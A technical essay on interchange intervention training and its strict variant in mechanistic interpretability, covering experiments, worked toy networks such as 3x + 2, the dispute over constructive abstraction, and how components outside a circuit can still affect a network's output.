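**ReaSCAN.** The network receives a command, such as walking to a yellow square, and a grid of objects, and must produce the sequence of moves. It combines a convolutional network for the grid with LSTMs for the command and the moves. The algorithm has variables for the target's size, colour and shape, each aligned with 25 dimensions of the noun's encoding. It also has variables for the vertical and horizontal distances to the target, each aligned with half of the 100-dimensional state from which the network starts generating moves. The four tests use a colour and shape never combined in training commands, a size and shape never combined, targets in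 a direction absent from training, and routes of 11 to 13 moves after training on at most ten. The table gives the share of entirely correct sequences, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | New colour | New size | New direction | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| IIT | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
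| IIT and multi-task | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

IIT clearly helped with new sizes, but multi-task training did slightly better on new colours. Combining the two gave the best performance and the highest IIA on every test. Even so, the combination failed on most examples with new directions or lengths, where its IIA was only 11.79% and 8.49% respectively. Supplying the right algorithm was not enough to make this network carry it out in unfamiliar cases.

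The third experiment used MQNLI, a natural language inference task. In earlier swap tests, BERT had partly followed a tree-shaped algorithm on this task. Given "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread", the model should answer "contradiction". Geiger and colleagues kept one intermediate variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases ("happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread"). They aligned it with BERT's activations at the verb's position in the first sentence, trying six layers in turn.

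IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the variable was at layer 6 or later, but did worse at earlier layers. Data augmentation gave perfect accuracy but very low IIA. This is the clearest of the three results, because both training methods produced the same behaviour but only IIT produced the chosen internal structure. The augmented model may still have computed the relation somewhere else, since nothing in its training favoured that position above the verb.

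Geiger and colleagues found that location also mattered for the images. Each quadrant had to sit directly above its own digit, probably because convolutions keep information local, and aligning the variables with layers nearer the output did not work. A researcher using IIT therefore has to choose an algorithm that suits the task and places in the architecture that can hold the algorithm's variables.

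### Testing a network and shaping one

How to interpret a high IIA depends on whether the researcher froze the network's weights or trained them using the swaps. With frozen weights, it is evidence about how the network already works. If the swaps were used to train the weights, a high IIA on held-out inputs shows that the training succeeded. It doesn't show how the network worked before, or whether another network trained on the task alone would have learned the same algorithm.

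Testing and IIT can use nearly identical code. *pyvene* (2024), which describes a software library for interventions, sets up a swap in the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 8. One further command lets gradients reach the model's own weights, so that the program can be used for IIT as well as testing.

Some methods train with swaps but leave the model frozen. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a reversible function that maps a hidden state to new coordinates, so that replacing a few of those coordinates transfers one feature from one input to another. Distributed alignment search, an older method, similarly learns a rotation of the residual stream. In both methods, training only finds where the model stores a variable, so the result is still a claim about the original model, although a flexible search has its own problems.

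The training target should depend on whether the network is being trained or is frozen. IIT trains towards the algorithm's answer, even where the network currently gives another, because the aim is to change the network. For a frozen model that makes mistakes, the algorithm's answer may be the wrong target. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which searches for the part of the residual stream that carries a variable, reports that training towards the model's own output distribution locates that part better when the model answers incorrectly.

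### Later uses of IIT

Huang and colleagues applied IIT to T5-small, an encoder-decoder language model. Such models split text into word pieces and often represent the letters inside them poorly. The algorithm has a variable for each letter, and the alignment assigns each variable 16 of the 512 dimensions in an early encoder layer. As with the digits, swaps can move a letter between positions. For example, when the task is to reverse a string, replacing the "c" in the base "abc" with the "d" from the source "def" gives the label "dba".

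With interchange intervention training (IIT), accuracy rose from 2.91% to 72.63% on scrambled words with word pieces absent from training. Accuracy on reversing unfamiliar strings rose from 0.25% to 28.01%, still far below the 99.09% of a model that reads text byte by byte. Accuracy on the hardest word-search test rose only from 64.13% to 64.82%. The gains on unfamiliar pieces depend on an extra step at test time, in which the researchers insert an average vector for each letter. The ordinary model has no separate letter vectors to average, so the comparison measures the combined effect of IIT and this step.

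The high-level model can also be another neural network. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) replaces the algorithm with a teacher network and trains a student to respond to aligned swaps as the teacher does, alongside three standard training losses. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to explanations. It starts from a frozen classifier that takes an image with text and decides, for instance, whether a meme is offensive. A fine-tuned GPT-2 small writes a sentence explaining the decision, and a second classifier, built like the first one's final layers, has to recover the decision from the language model's output. Each training step picks a random 20% of the neurons in both classifiers, makes the same swap in each, and penalises any difference between the resulting predictions.

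They scored the explanations on four classifiers and three datasets. They altered the original classifier's internal representation so that its decision changed, then checked whether the explainer's output changed with it. The score also counts how often the explainer produced a usable answer. The full method beat versions without the swap loss in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Its margins over the better of those versions ranged from less than half a point to about 34 points. The full method also has a loss that pulls the two classifiers' weights together. Because the comparison adds both losses at once, it can't show how much of the gain is due to the swaps.

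IIT has become more closely tied to circuits because researchers use it to produce transformers whose algorithm is known. Gupta and colleagues developed a stricter version for this purpose, which also stops components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this version to study whether two models share an algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and produced 100 transformers for each, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the models' activations with a score that is high when two models appear to share an algorithm. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it distinguished the two broad methods without requiring a description of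 either.

Training can fail even when the network has a correct program to imitate. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used the strict version to train a transformer for each of 30 candidate programs. It discarded 21 because the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one more because its program took too long to compile, which left eight. This success rate is much lower than the 2022 experiments suggest, although those covered three tasks and the strict version places more requirements on the network.

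In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) pursue a similar goal by distillation. They transferred three RASP programs into an already trained language model and could then read the programs' variables from a subspace of its residual stream. The model also did better than their baseline on inputs unlike those in training. This work is closer than the 2022 experiments to the case of most interest, a general language model that contains a known algorithm, but it covers only three small programs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* that no state-of-the-art model yet had an architecture or loss designed around interpretability.

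All these methods need someone to supply the structure, as a program or another network. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, drops that requirement with a method he calls self-interventional learning. A procedure disables or substitutes parts of a network, measures how much the output changes, and trains a separate predictor on the results to estimate the effects of untested interventions. In an artificial network of 24 components with known roles, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method identified components that could stand in for each other, but did not reliably identify those that work only in combination. Using the predictions to choose changes to the network did not significantly outperform a simpler policy based directly on the measured effects. The predictor learns which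 parts matter and how they depend on each other, but not what each part should compute, which IIT specifies from the start.

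## How components outside the circuit can still do the work

Interchange intervention training (IIT) never swaps components outside the alignment, so a network can reach zero loss even when those components do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with an algorithm that computes 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The network below is a similar but simpler one, invented here to make the numbers easy to check.

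### A network for 3x + 2

The algorithm has one intermediate variable, V, which holds x, and it outputs 3V + 2. The network has two internal components, A and B:

A = x

B = 2A + 2

output = A + B

The alignment places V at A and leaves B outside the circuit. The network is correct for every x, since x + 2x + 2 = 3x + 2. The table shows the results for base input 1 and source input 4.

| Intervention | A | B | Network's output | Output if A alone did the work |
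|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap A | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Swap B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Swap A, hold B at its base value | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

IIT only swaps A. For any base b and source s, this swap sets A to s, so B becomes 2s + 2 and the output is 3s + 2, as the algorithm predicts. The squared-error loss is therefore zero for every pair, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

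IIT does not penalize the network for using B because B lies downstream of A. Whenever IIT swaps A, the network recomputes B from the new value, so A and B agree in every run that contributes to the loss. They disagree only if someone swaps B alone or holds it fixed while swapping A.

Swapping B alone gives b + 2s + 2, which is correct only when b and s are equal. If the inputs are the ten digits, swapping B makes the output wrong on 90% of input pairs, so its node effect is 90%. Mean ablation also reveals the problem. B averages 11 over the digits, so the ablated network outputs x + 11, which is wrong for all ten.

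Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that A holds x and that the output follows from it, that is true, and B is part of how the network gets from V to 3V + 2. But if the claim is that A and the output node are the whole circuit, it is false, because B does the doubling and adds the 2.

### Why training puts work there

IIT leaves B unchecked and also trains it to contribute, because after a swap of A, the error propagates back through every weight above the swap, including B's.

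Suppose the output is kA + B, with B = wA + c, and training can adjust k, w and c. The output is then (k + w)A + c, and the loss is zero whenever k + w = 3 and c = 2. The network in the table, with k = 1 and w = 2, is one of many such solutions. The gradients for k and w are both the error times A, so gradient descent changes k and w by the same amount at each step. If both start at zero, both end at 1.5, and B supplies half of the slope. Among the zero-loss solutions, B is constant only when k = 3 and w = 0, and the loss gives training no reason to reach that solution over the others.

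### Components that run in parallel

IIT would detect B if B took its value directly from the input. Let B = 2x + 2, with everything else unchanged. The network still gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but copying A's value from the run on input 4 into the run on input 1 now leaves B at 4, and the output is 8 instead of 14. Over the ten digits, IIA drops from 100% to 10%.

This holds more generally. Suppose A carries everything the algorithm needs to produce its output, and a second component P runs parallel to it, so that neither depends on the other. The network's output is some function f of the two, and h(x) is the correct answer for x. Zero loss over all pairs means that, for every base b and source s,

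f(A(s), P(b)) = h(s)

Swapping P instead of A makes the network compute f(A(b), P(s)). Swapping A with s as the base and b as the source produces the same state, so by the same equation the output is still h(b), the correct answer for b. IIT has in effect already tested P, because every swap of P is a swap of A with the two inputs reversed.

The argument requires both orders of each pair, but researchers train on a sample. It also treats everything parallel to A as a single block, but two parallel components can each affect the output and still cancel. If P₁ and P₂ both hold x and the output is 3A + 2 + P₁ − P₂, every swap of A gives the right answer, and so does every swap of P₁ and P₂ together. Swapping only P₁ from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1 gives 8 instead of 5.

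If A doesn't carry all the information needed to compute the output, the output may also have to depend on a parallel component. In the earlier network that adds three digits, one component holds a + b and the other holds c. Swapping the second component's value changes the answer, and by the reversal argument, the new answer is exactly what the algorithm predicts for the new c.

In a transformer, the heads in one layer run in parallel. The MLP block in that layer and everything in later layers can read what a head writes to the residual stream, so they may lie downstream of it. For a circuit component in an early layer, most of the network may be downstream. Components in earlier layers can also go untested. If an earlier head outside the circuit computes x and A only copies it, swapping A overwrites the copy without testing that head.

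### The dispute over constructive abstraction

Geiger and colleagues write that the condition which zero loss guarantees is a constructive abstraction in the sense of Beckers and Halpern. On a web page about the work of Gupta and colleagues, Rohan Gupta, the first author, objects that it is something weaker. The formal version of his objection, which he had the language model Claude write out, goes as follows:

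1. Under Beckers and Halpern's definition, a constructive abstraction must also be a strong abstraction.
2. Strong abstraction covers interventions on off-circuit components too. Fixing one of them matches the empty intervention, so it must not change the network's output.
3. IIT never intervenes on off-circuit components, so zero loss cannot guarantee this.

These steps are sound, and the 3x + 2 network confirms the conclusion. Fixing B at 10 on input 1 changes the output from 5 to 11, even though the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing.

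Beckers and Halpern's energy example fails for the same reason. They fix it by disallowing interventions on the mass alone. The result is a τ-abstraction, the least strict of their three relations.

The same repair works for 3x + 2. If the only permitted interventions are the empty one and those on A, zero loss here establishes that the algorithm is what Beckers and Halpern call a τ-abstraction of the network.

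The label that Geiger and colleagues used, "constructive abstraction," fits a later definition better. *Causal Abstraction* keeps the name but matches interventions only when they target complete groups of aligned variables, and it explicitly excludes the leftover group. It removes a leftover variable by connecting the variable's parents directly to its children. Because B equals 2A + 2, removing it turns the output A + B into 3A + 2, which is the algorithm.

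Under this definition, a neuron left out of the circuit can still strongly affect the output, as an example in the paper shows. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers with three hidden neurons. One holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, another does the same for x₂ − x₁, and the third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half their total. The paper's rewritten version has no third neuron, and its output uses x₁ and x₂ directly. In the original network, the output on (1, 2) is (0 + 1 + 3)/2 = 2, but replacing the third neuron's value with its value on (4, 5) changes the output to (0 + 1 + 9)/2 = 5.

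Gupta is right about the definition that Geiger and colleagues cited, and their theorem is also correct. Gupta accepts that the proof works for the interventions they considered, but says that this isn't what researchers want from it. Gupta's objection seems right when the goal is to isolate a circuit. The later definition is suitable for finding where a network holds a variable, but it allows any number of unlisted components between that variable and the output.

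### Values that no input produces

Gupta supports the objection with a counterexample, a network with one aligned hidden unit and one outside the circuit. The IIT loss is zero, but setting the off-circuit unit to a certain value flips the output. Swapping in the unit's activation from another input can cause this flip only if some input produces that value.

If the aligned unit and the off-circuit unit are in the same hidden layer and the loss over all input pairs is zero, no input can give the off-circuit unit a value that would flip the output. Otherwise, swapping in that value would flip the output and make the loss nonzero. A minimal example is a network with an input x that is 0 or 1, an aligned unit h₁ = x, and an off-circuit unit h₂ that is 0 on every input. The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 0.5. Setting h₂ to 1 when x is 0 flips the answer, but swapping in the value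 of h₂ from another input has no effect because that value is also 0.

No training method based on swaps can detect this, including strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which penalizes a model when swapping an off-circuit component changes the output. The formal objection goes too far in presenting that penalty as exactly the missing condition, because Beckers and Halpern's definition also covers values that never occur. *Causal Abstraction* makes a related point about activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. Steering may act on a vector that is the same for every input, and an interchange intervention on such a vector has no effect.

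The 3x + 2 network is a better practical counterexample. B equals 10 when the input is 4, so swapping B reveals the problem and training can penalise it.

Sensitivity to values that no input produces could still matter if someone later steers the model, zero-ablates a component or uses new kinds of input. The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* illustrates the risk with new inputs. It describes a model with two variables that are equal on every permitted input, although only one of them causes the output. Under the post's version of causal abstraction, a high-level model that names the wrong variable as the cause still passes, but it makes a false prediction once the two variables can differ. One commenter suggests that such an explanation should state that it holds only when the variables are equal. Another commenter accepts that this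 would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good.

### Leakage in trained transformers

The examples so far show that off-circuit components can do part of the computation, but not that this happens after ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues measured this on 16 tasks, using transformers compiled by Tracr as the algorithms. They gave each new transformer up to four attention heads per layer, where the compiled models usually have one or two, so that some heads would have no role. They matched each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each MLP block to the MLP block in that layer. They trained one set of models with the strictness penalty and another with the penalty's weight set to zero, which is ordinary IIT. The IIT models reached 100% IIA on held-out inputs.

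They then swapped every component individually and recorded its node effect. For tasks with a numerical output, they counted a change of 0.05 or more. They also used a finer measure based on KL divergence, which records how far the model's output probabilities are from the correct answer for the base input:

d = (KL after the swap − KL on the base input) / (KL on the source input − KL on the base input)

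A score of 0 means that the swap did not move the output away from the correct answer, and a score of 1 means that it moved the output as far away as running the source input itself would have. The score can reflect a shift in the probabilities even if the top answer stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues first compared IIT models with compiled Tracr models on seven sampled tasks. Off-circuit nodes consistently had high effects in the IIT models and low effects in the Tracr models. On a finer measure, off-circuit nodes also scored high in most of the IIT models for five sampled classification tasks. A plot of all 16 tasks shows a number of off-circuit nodes with much larger effects under IIT than under strict training. They conclude that the IIT models do not correctly implement the intended circuits.

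This is good evidence that perfect IIA can coexist with substantial leakage in trained transformers, but it is less informative about how much leakage there is. The paper presents the IIT results as charts and describes the leaking nodes in the 16-task plot as "several", while Gupta's page uses "plenty". The charts also don't distinguish components downstream of the circuit from those that are upstream of it or cancel each other out.

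In the 3x + 2 network, B could be defended as part of a step that the algorithm includes but does not assign to any component. That defence is weaker in these experiments because the algorithm is itself a transformer, and each of its working heads and MLP blocks has a counterpart in the trained model. An off-circuit head with a large effect is therefore either doing work that the alignment assigned to another component or interfering with that work.

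Interference may explain much of this. Gupta suggests that off-circuit nodes kept adding noise to the dimensions meant for the circuit's signal, perhaps because the residual streams were very small and training began from random weights. A wider residual stream might make it easier to separate the signal from the noise, but the IIT loss would still not train the network to suppress those nodes as long as the aligned swaps produced the correct outputs.

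## Strict training: penalising any effect from outside the circuit

Gupta and colleagues turn IIT into strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) by adding one term, the strictness loss:

Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(L_θ, b, s, U) )

The sum runs over pairs of base input b and source input s. U is a component to which the alignment assigns no variable, and y_b is the correct answer for b. IIT has to run the algorithm with a matching swap to find each label, but here the label is y_b, because a component with no role in the task should not affect the answer.

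### The penalty applied to 3x + 2

In the 3x + 2 network, where B = wA + c and the output is kA + B, the IIT loss is zero whenever k + w = 3 and c = 2.

Replacing B's value on the base input b with its value on the source input s gives the output kb + ws + c. This equals 3b + 2 for every pair of inputs only if k = 3, w = 0 and c = 2, so the strictness loss leaves a single solution, in which B no longer depends on x.

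Training can also reach it easily. Suppose ordinary IIT has finished at k = w = 1.5 and c = 2. The error on a swap of B is then 1.5(s − b). If the loss is squared error and gradients flow through both the base run and the source run, the average gradient over all pairs lowers w and raises k by the same amount. Their sum stays at 3, so the IIT loss remains zero as w shrinks towards 0.

B still adds 2 to every answer at the end of training. The strictness loss does not penalise this, because swapping B replaces a 2 with another 2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that off-circuit components can still contribute a constant, which matters if someone later sets them to zero. They also write that the loss makes these components constant on the task's inputs. In fact it requires less than that, since a component can vary as long as the variation does not affect the answer.

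The penalty also requires the alignment to be complete. In the network that adds three digits, with a + b in L1 and c in L2, aligning only a + b is harmless under IIT. Under SIIT, L2 then counts as off-circuit, and the strictness loss penalises the network for getting c from it. If L1 and L2 are the only routes to the output, the two losses cannot both reach zero. The researcher has to give c its own variable and align it with L2.

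### Three losses, three updates

Each training round takes a base input and a source input and follows these steps, which Gupta and colleagues give as Algorithm 1.

1. Pick a high-level variable at random, compute the IIT loss for a swap of that variable, multiply it by the IIT weight, and update the network.
2. Pick one off-circuit component at random and swap it. Compare the output with the correct answer for the base input, multiply by the strictness weight, and update the network again.
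3. Run the network on the base input with no swap. Compare the output with the correct answer, multiply by the behaviour weight, and update a third time.

The third loss is the ordinary supervised loss. Gupta and colleagues include it, as Geiger and colleagues did, so that the network does not overfit to runs in which something has been swapped. Without it, training would hardly ever include runs without swaps, which are the only kind that occur in normal use.

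All three losses use cross-entropy when the task is classification and mean squared error when the output is a number. The IIT and behaviour weights are both 1, and the strictness weight ranges from 0.4 to 10 depending on the task.

Updating three times per batch is unusual. Normally the losses are added together and the network is updated once. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) report that a single combined update did worse, both for Gupta's team and in their own experiments with the default settings of Adam, the optimiser both groups used. They found it troubling that separate updates worked better, because these move the network towards the minima of three different functions in turn. The single update later worked with different optimiser settings.

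### Measuring what leaks

Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the share of off-circuit swaps that leave the output unchanged. It gives one number for the whole network. To see which components leak, Gupta and colleagues compute the node effect of each component V over N pairs of inputs:

effect(V) = (1/N) · Σ 1[ IntInv(L, b, s, V) ≠ y_b ]

The comparison is with the correct answer, not the network's output before the swap, so a component that does nothing can appear to have an effect if the network already gets b wrong. When the network's accuracy is perfect, this problem disappears and SIIA equals 1 minus the average node effect of the off-circuit components, assuming each is swapped equally often.

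Off-circuit components should have a node effect of 0, but components in the circuit need not have an effect of 1. In the three-digit network, swapping a + b leaves the answer correct whenever the source digits have the same sum as the original digits. This occurs in 670 of the 10,000 combinations, so the node effect of L1 is 93.3% even though the network follows the algorithm perfectly. A circuit component's effect should therefore be compared with that of its counterpart in the high-level model.

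For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues add the normalised KL divergence introduced in the previous section. This divergence is unstable when b and s have the same correct answer, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### The models

Compiled Tracr models solve the problem of completeness when used as the algorithm, because they already contain a component for every step of the computation. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 RASP programs from a few examples, and the main results come from 16 of them. The programs perform small tasks, such as labelling a sequence of numbers as rising or falling, removing consecutive duplicates, or flagging spam by keyword.

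The number of heads and the random alignment within each layer are the same as in the IIT comparison. The heads are half as wide as the compiled ones. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, and the MLP blocks are four times as wide as the stream.

For each task, Gupta and colleagues drew 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs and used the compiled model's outputs as the answers. They trained in batches of 512 until IIA and SIIA both reached 100% on a separate validation set. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

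Another model performs indirect object identification (IOI). It has 6 layers with 4 heads each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 16-dimensional heads. Its high-level model is a hand-written simplification of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The original circuit has 26 heads, and the simplification has one from each of the three main groups. The duplicate-token head outputs the position where a repeated token first occurred, or −1 if no token is repeated.

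This model needed a different mix of losses in training. The IIT and strictness losses apply only to the last token, where the answer goes, and count ten times as much as the cross-entropy loss on the other tokens.

The alignment is also much coarser here, because each high-level node corresponds to a whole layer of the network. All the heads in an aligned layer therefore count as part of the circuit, and the strictness loss acts only on the remaining layers. The model can provide evidence that SIIT works with a circuit not compiled from RASP, but not that SIIT confines a step of that circuit to one head.

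### Results under swaps

The table gives node effects for the 16 main models and the IOI model. An effect of 0.09 means that swapping the component made the output wrong on 9% of pairs. The first two tasks have numerical outputs, for which the tolerance is again 0.05.

| Task | Strictness weight | In-circuit effect, median (range) | Highest off-circuit effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 10 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.09 |
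| Fraction of open minus closed tokens | 0.4 | 0.86 (0.71–0.99) | 0.00 |
| Copy the input unchanged | 0.4 | 0.50 (0.00–1.00) | 0.01 |
| Label the trend of a number sequence | 0.4 | 0.67 (0.23–1.00) | 0.00 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.01 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.4 | 0.69 (0.37–1.00) | 0.00 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.5 | 0.14 (0.13–1.00) | 0.04 |
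| Nine other classification tasks | 0.4 or 1 | 1.00 (1.00–1.00) | 0.00 |
| IOI | 0.4 | 0.99 (0.48–1.00) | 0.001 |

Off-circuit effects are zero to two decimal places in 12 of the 16 main models, a large improvement on the IIT models. The normalised KL divergence also clearly separates components inside the circuit from those outside it in the five tasks for which Gupta and colleagues plot it. It is noisier, probably because the models were trained to give correct answers rather than to match a particular distribution over them. Replacing single components by their average gives much the same result as swapping them, but setting them to zero does not.

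Effects inside the circuit vary much more. In 11 of the 16 models, every circuit component changes the answer on nearly every pair, but in the model that extracts unique tokens, half the components do so on at most 14% of pairs. In the copying task, at least one circuit component has no measurable effect. A low node effect therefore does not prove that a component lies outside the circuit, even in a model built to have that circuit.

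The model that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x" leaks the most, even though it had by far the largest strictness weight. The narrow tolerance for numerical answers may partly explain this, but the other numerical task shows no leakage at a weight of 0.4.

It is also a little odd that a model trained to 100% SIIA has a component with an effect of 0.09. Anders and Garriga-Alonso mention that the original code computed IIA for only one component per validation batch. If it sampled SIIA the same way, training could have stopped before every component had been properly checked.

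I would not read these numbers as an independent test of the circuits, since training and evaluation use the same intervention.

The network has learned to withstand one kind of disturbance, applied to one component at a time, on inputs like those it was trained on, and the evidence is strong within those limits.

Gupta and colleagues later added 69 models, trained with a modified recipe, for a total of 86. The collection is less varied than its size suggests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* examined the 84 pairs of model and task compiled from RASP and excluded one because the released model is defective. It excluded another 48 because, at the level of whole attention heads, each had the same circuit as one of eight pairs it kept. Many of the added programs just apply a single function, such as a sine or a square root, to each number in the input, so it isn't surprising that their circuits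 are the same.

### The strictness weight and the random seed

A heavier strictness penalty suppresses leakage but can hinder learning of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues varied the penalty's weight on four randomly chosen tasks, keeping the other two weights at 1 and allowing at most ten passes through the training data. The best value on average was 0.5. SIIA fell at lower weights and IIA fell at higher ones, with the metrics dropping by up to 20% below 0.5 and by at most 10% above it.

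Anders and Garriga-Alonso offer a reason for the tension. Both the strictness loss and the behaviour loss train the network to give the correct answer, but the behaviour loss lets it use all of its parts, while the strictness loss requires it to work without the parts that have no role in the circuit.

The result also depends on the random seed. Across ten seeds on each of seven tasks, with 20 passes through the data, some tasks gave almost the same scores every time and others varied a lot. The paper reports average standard deviations of 8.07 points for SIIA, 9.37 for IIA and 7.04 for accuracy. A caption in the same appendix gives the variable tasks a spread of about 4 to 5%, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. Either way, a single failed run is weak evidence that a network can't hold a given circuit.

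The table of node effects describes runs that reached the target, and the paper doesn't report how many did not. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 21 of 30 candidate programs failed, which suggests that many runs could fail on new tasks. On a web page about the project, Gupta recalls that getting the method to work on Tracr programs took far too long, and concludes that it doesn't scale. One reason Gupta gives is that the number of interventions needed to check everything grows exponentially. With 20 off-circuit components, there are already more than a million different sets to swap.

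### Two simpler fixes that did worse

The strictness loss penalises leakage from components outside the circuit. The team also tried blocking gradients from flowing outside the circuit and freezing the weights of the off-circuit components, which seem like more direct ways to stop training from recruiting them. According to Gupta, neither worked as well as the strictness loss.

The 3x + 2 network shows how freezing can fail. Suppose B starts with a random weight of w = 0.7 and a constant of 2, and the researcher freezes both. Training can still adjust k, which settles at 2.3 because 2.3 + 0.7 = 3. The network is then correct on every input and on every swap of A. But swapping B from a run on 4 into a run on 1 changes the output from 5 to 7.1. Freezing kept B from learning, but B still passes on information about x, and the rest of the network has adapted to it.

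Gupta guesses something similar, blaming the same noise from off-circuit components that may explain the leakage under IIT. The strictness loss greatly shrank some of these components' outputs, which neither of the other methods had a way to do. This is a recollection without published figures, and the alternatives might do better in a larger or already trained network.

Freezing the off-circuit weights at zero would stop the leakage, but it would also leave the unused components empty, which is the main complaint about Tracr models.

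### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to get known circuits inside networks that resemble ordinary ones. They support the claim of resemblance by comparing their models with "natural" ones, which are transformers trained on the same tasks in the usual way.

One comparison used KL divergence to measure how far each model's histogram of weights was from that of a naturally trained model. On the task of computing the fraction of tokens that are "x", the Tracr model scored 6.87, the SIIT model 0.16 and the IIT model 0.12.

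This shows that SIIT models don't have Tracr's peculiar weights, but very little else, because a histogram ignores where the weights are in a matrix. Shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy what it computes without changing its histogram. The figures also come from a single task.

The other comparison, of behaviour under ablation, is more informative. It uses ACDC, an automatic method that looks for a circuit by removing connections that change the output by less than a chosen threshold when removed. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated every component it rejected, and recorded the accuracy that remained. They then correlated each model's series of accuracies with the natural model's. The correlations below are averaged over five tasks.

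| Model | Correlation with natural model |
|---|---|
| Tracr | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.86 |

SIIT models also did better than Tracr models in a plot of 11 randomly chosen tasks. Accuracy tends to fall as ACDC rejects more components, so any two models should show some correlation. The difference between 0.57 and 0.80 is therefore more meaningful than the 0.80 alone.

IIT models resemble natural ones slightly more than SIIT models do, on both measures. Gupta and colleagues think this is likely because IIT leaves so many components unrestricted, though they consider the differences too small to support a substantial claim. The direction is to be expected, because ordinary training does not penalise unneeded components for affecting the output. A network in which they have no effect is therefore unusual in that respect, even if its weights look natural. If the difference is real, training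 a model so that we know where its circuit is also makes the model slightly less natural.

The comparison is also limited because its correlations come from networks with fewer components to suppress than the models in the main results, whose realism is in question. To avoid differences caused by the number of connections, the researchers trained special SIIT and natural models with the same architecture as the compiled Tracr model, and aligned each component with its exact counterpart. The models in the main results have extra heads that the strictness loss has to silence.

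Gupta and colleagues also noticed that the gradients in SIIT models were very small, which counts against the models' realism. This may be because training continued until IIA and SIIA were both perfect. Methods that use gradients to estimate which connections matter may do badly on these models simply because the gradients are small, which complicates any ranking of discovery methods.

The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. In *Add new models*, Iván Arcuschin (iarcuschin), another co-author of the paper, uploaded a weight file of about 15 kilobytes, enough for fewer than 4,000 parameters at four bytes each. Another file, for a program that reverses a sequence if it is in ascending order, could hold about 670,000. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and its components have to serve many tasks at once, so a head that is off-circuit for one behaviour is usually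 needed for others. Because each SIIT model performs only one task, training can silence an off-circuit head without harming anything else.

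## Further constraints that keep a circuit clean

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) swaps one off-circuit component at a time, using only values that the component takes on other inputs. A network can pass every such test and still perform part of the computation outside its circuit. Researchers have proposed remedies for several of the remaining problems, but have tested few of these remedies separately.

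### Off-circuit components that back each other up

The network below, invented for this example, copies an input x that is either 0 or 1. The alignment maps x to A and leaves B₁ and B₂ outside the circuit.

A = x

B₁ = A

B₂ = A

output = the majority of A, B₁ and B₂

The table uses base input 0 and source input 1.

| Intervention | A | B₁ | B₂ | Network's output | Output if A alone did the work |
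|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap B₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap B₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap B₁ and B₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap A, hold B₁ and B₂ at their base values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SIIT makes only the three single swaps, and the network passes them all, with IIA and SIIA both at 100% and a node effect of 0 for both B₁ and B₂. But B₁ and B₂ agree on every ordinary input, so together they outvote A, which affects the output only through them (last row).

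Mean ablation would miss this too. If 0 and 1 are equally common, B₁ and B₂ both average 0.5. The majority is 1 when the three values add up to more than 1.5. Replacing B₁ and B₂ with their averages makes the sum A + 1, so the output is still correct.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe a similar risk in a model with three attention heads and one MLP block, where two of the heads are off-circuit. If training swaps only one of those two at a time, both can learn to compute what the circuit head computes, and the MLP block can ignore whichever signal differs from the other two. To prevent this, they swap a random subset of the off-circuit components, including each with probability one half. In the majority network, this swaps B₁ and B₂ together in a quarter of draws, and the strictness loss then penalises the wrong answer.

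Any two given off-circuit components are swapped together in a quarter of draws, whether the network has two such components or 20. Larger groups of copies are no harder to catch. If four off-circuit components copied A and the output were the majority value among A and its copies, at least three copies would have to change to flip the output, which happens in 5 of 16 draws. Random subsets are much less useful against a fault that appears only when all 20 off-circuit components change at once, which happens about once in a million draws.

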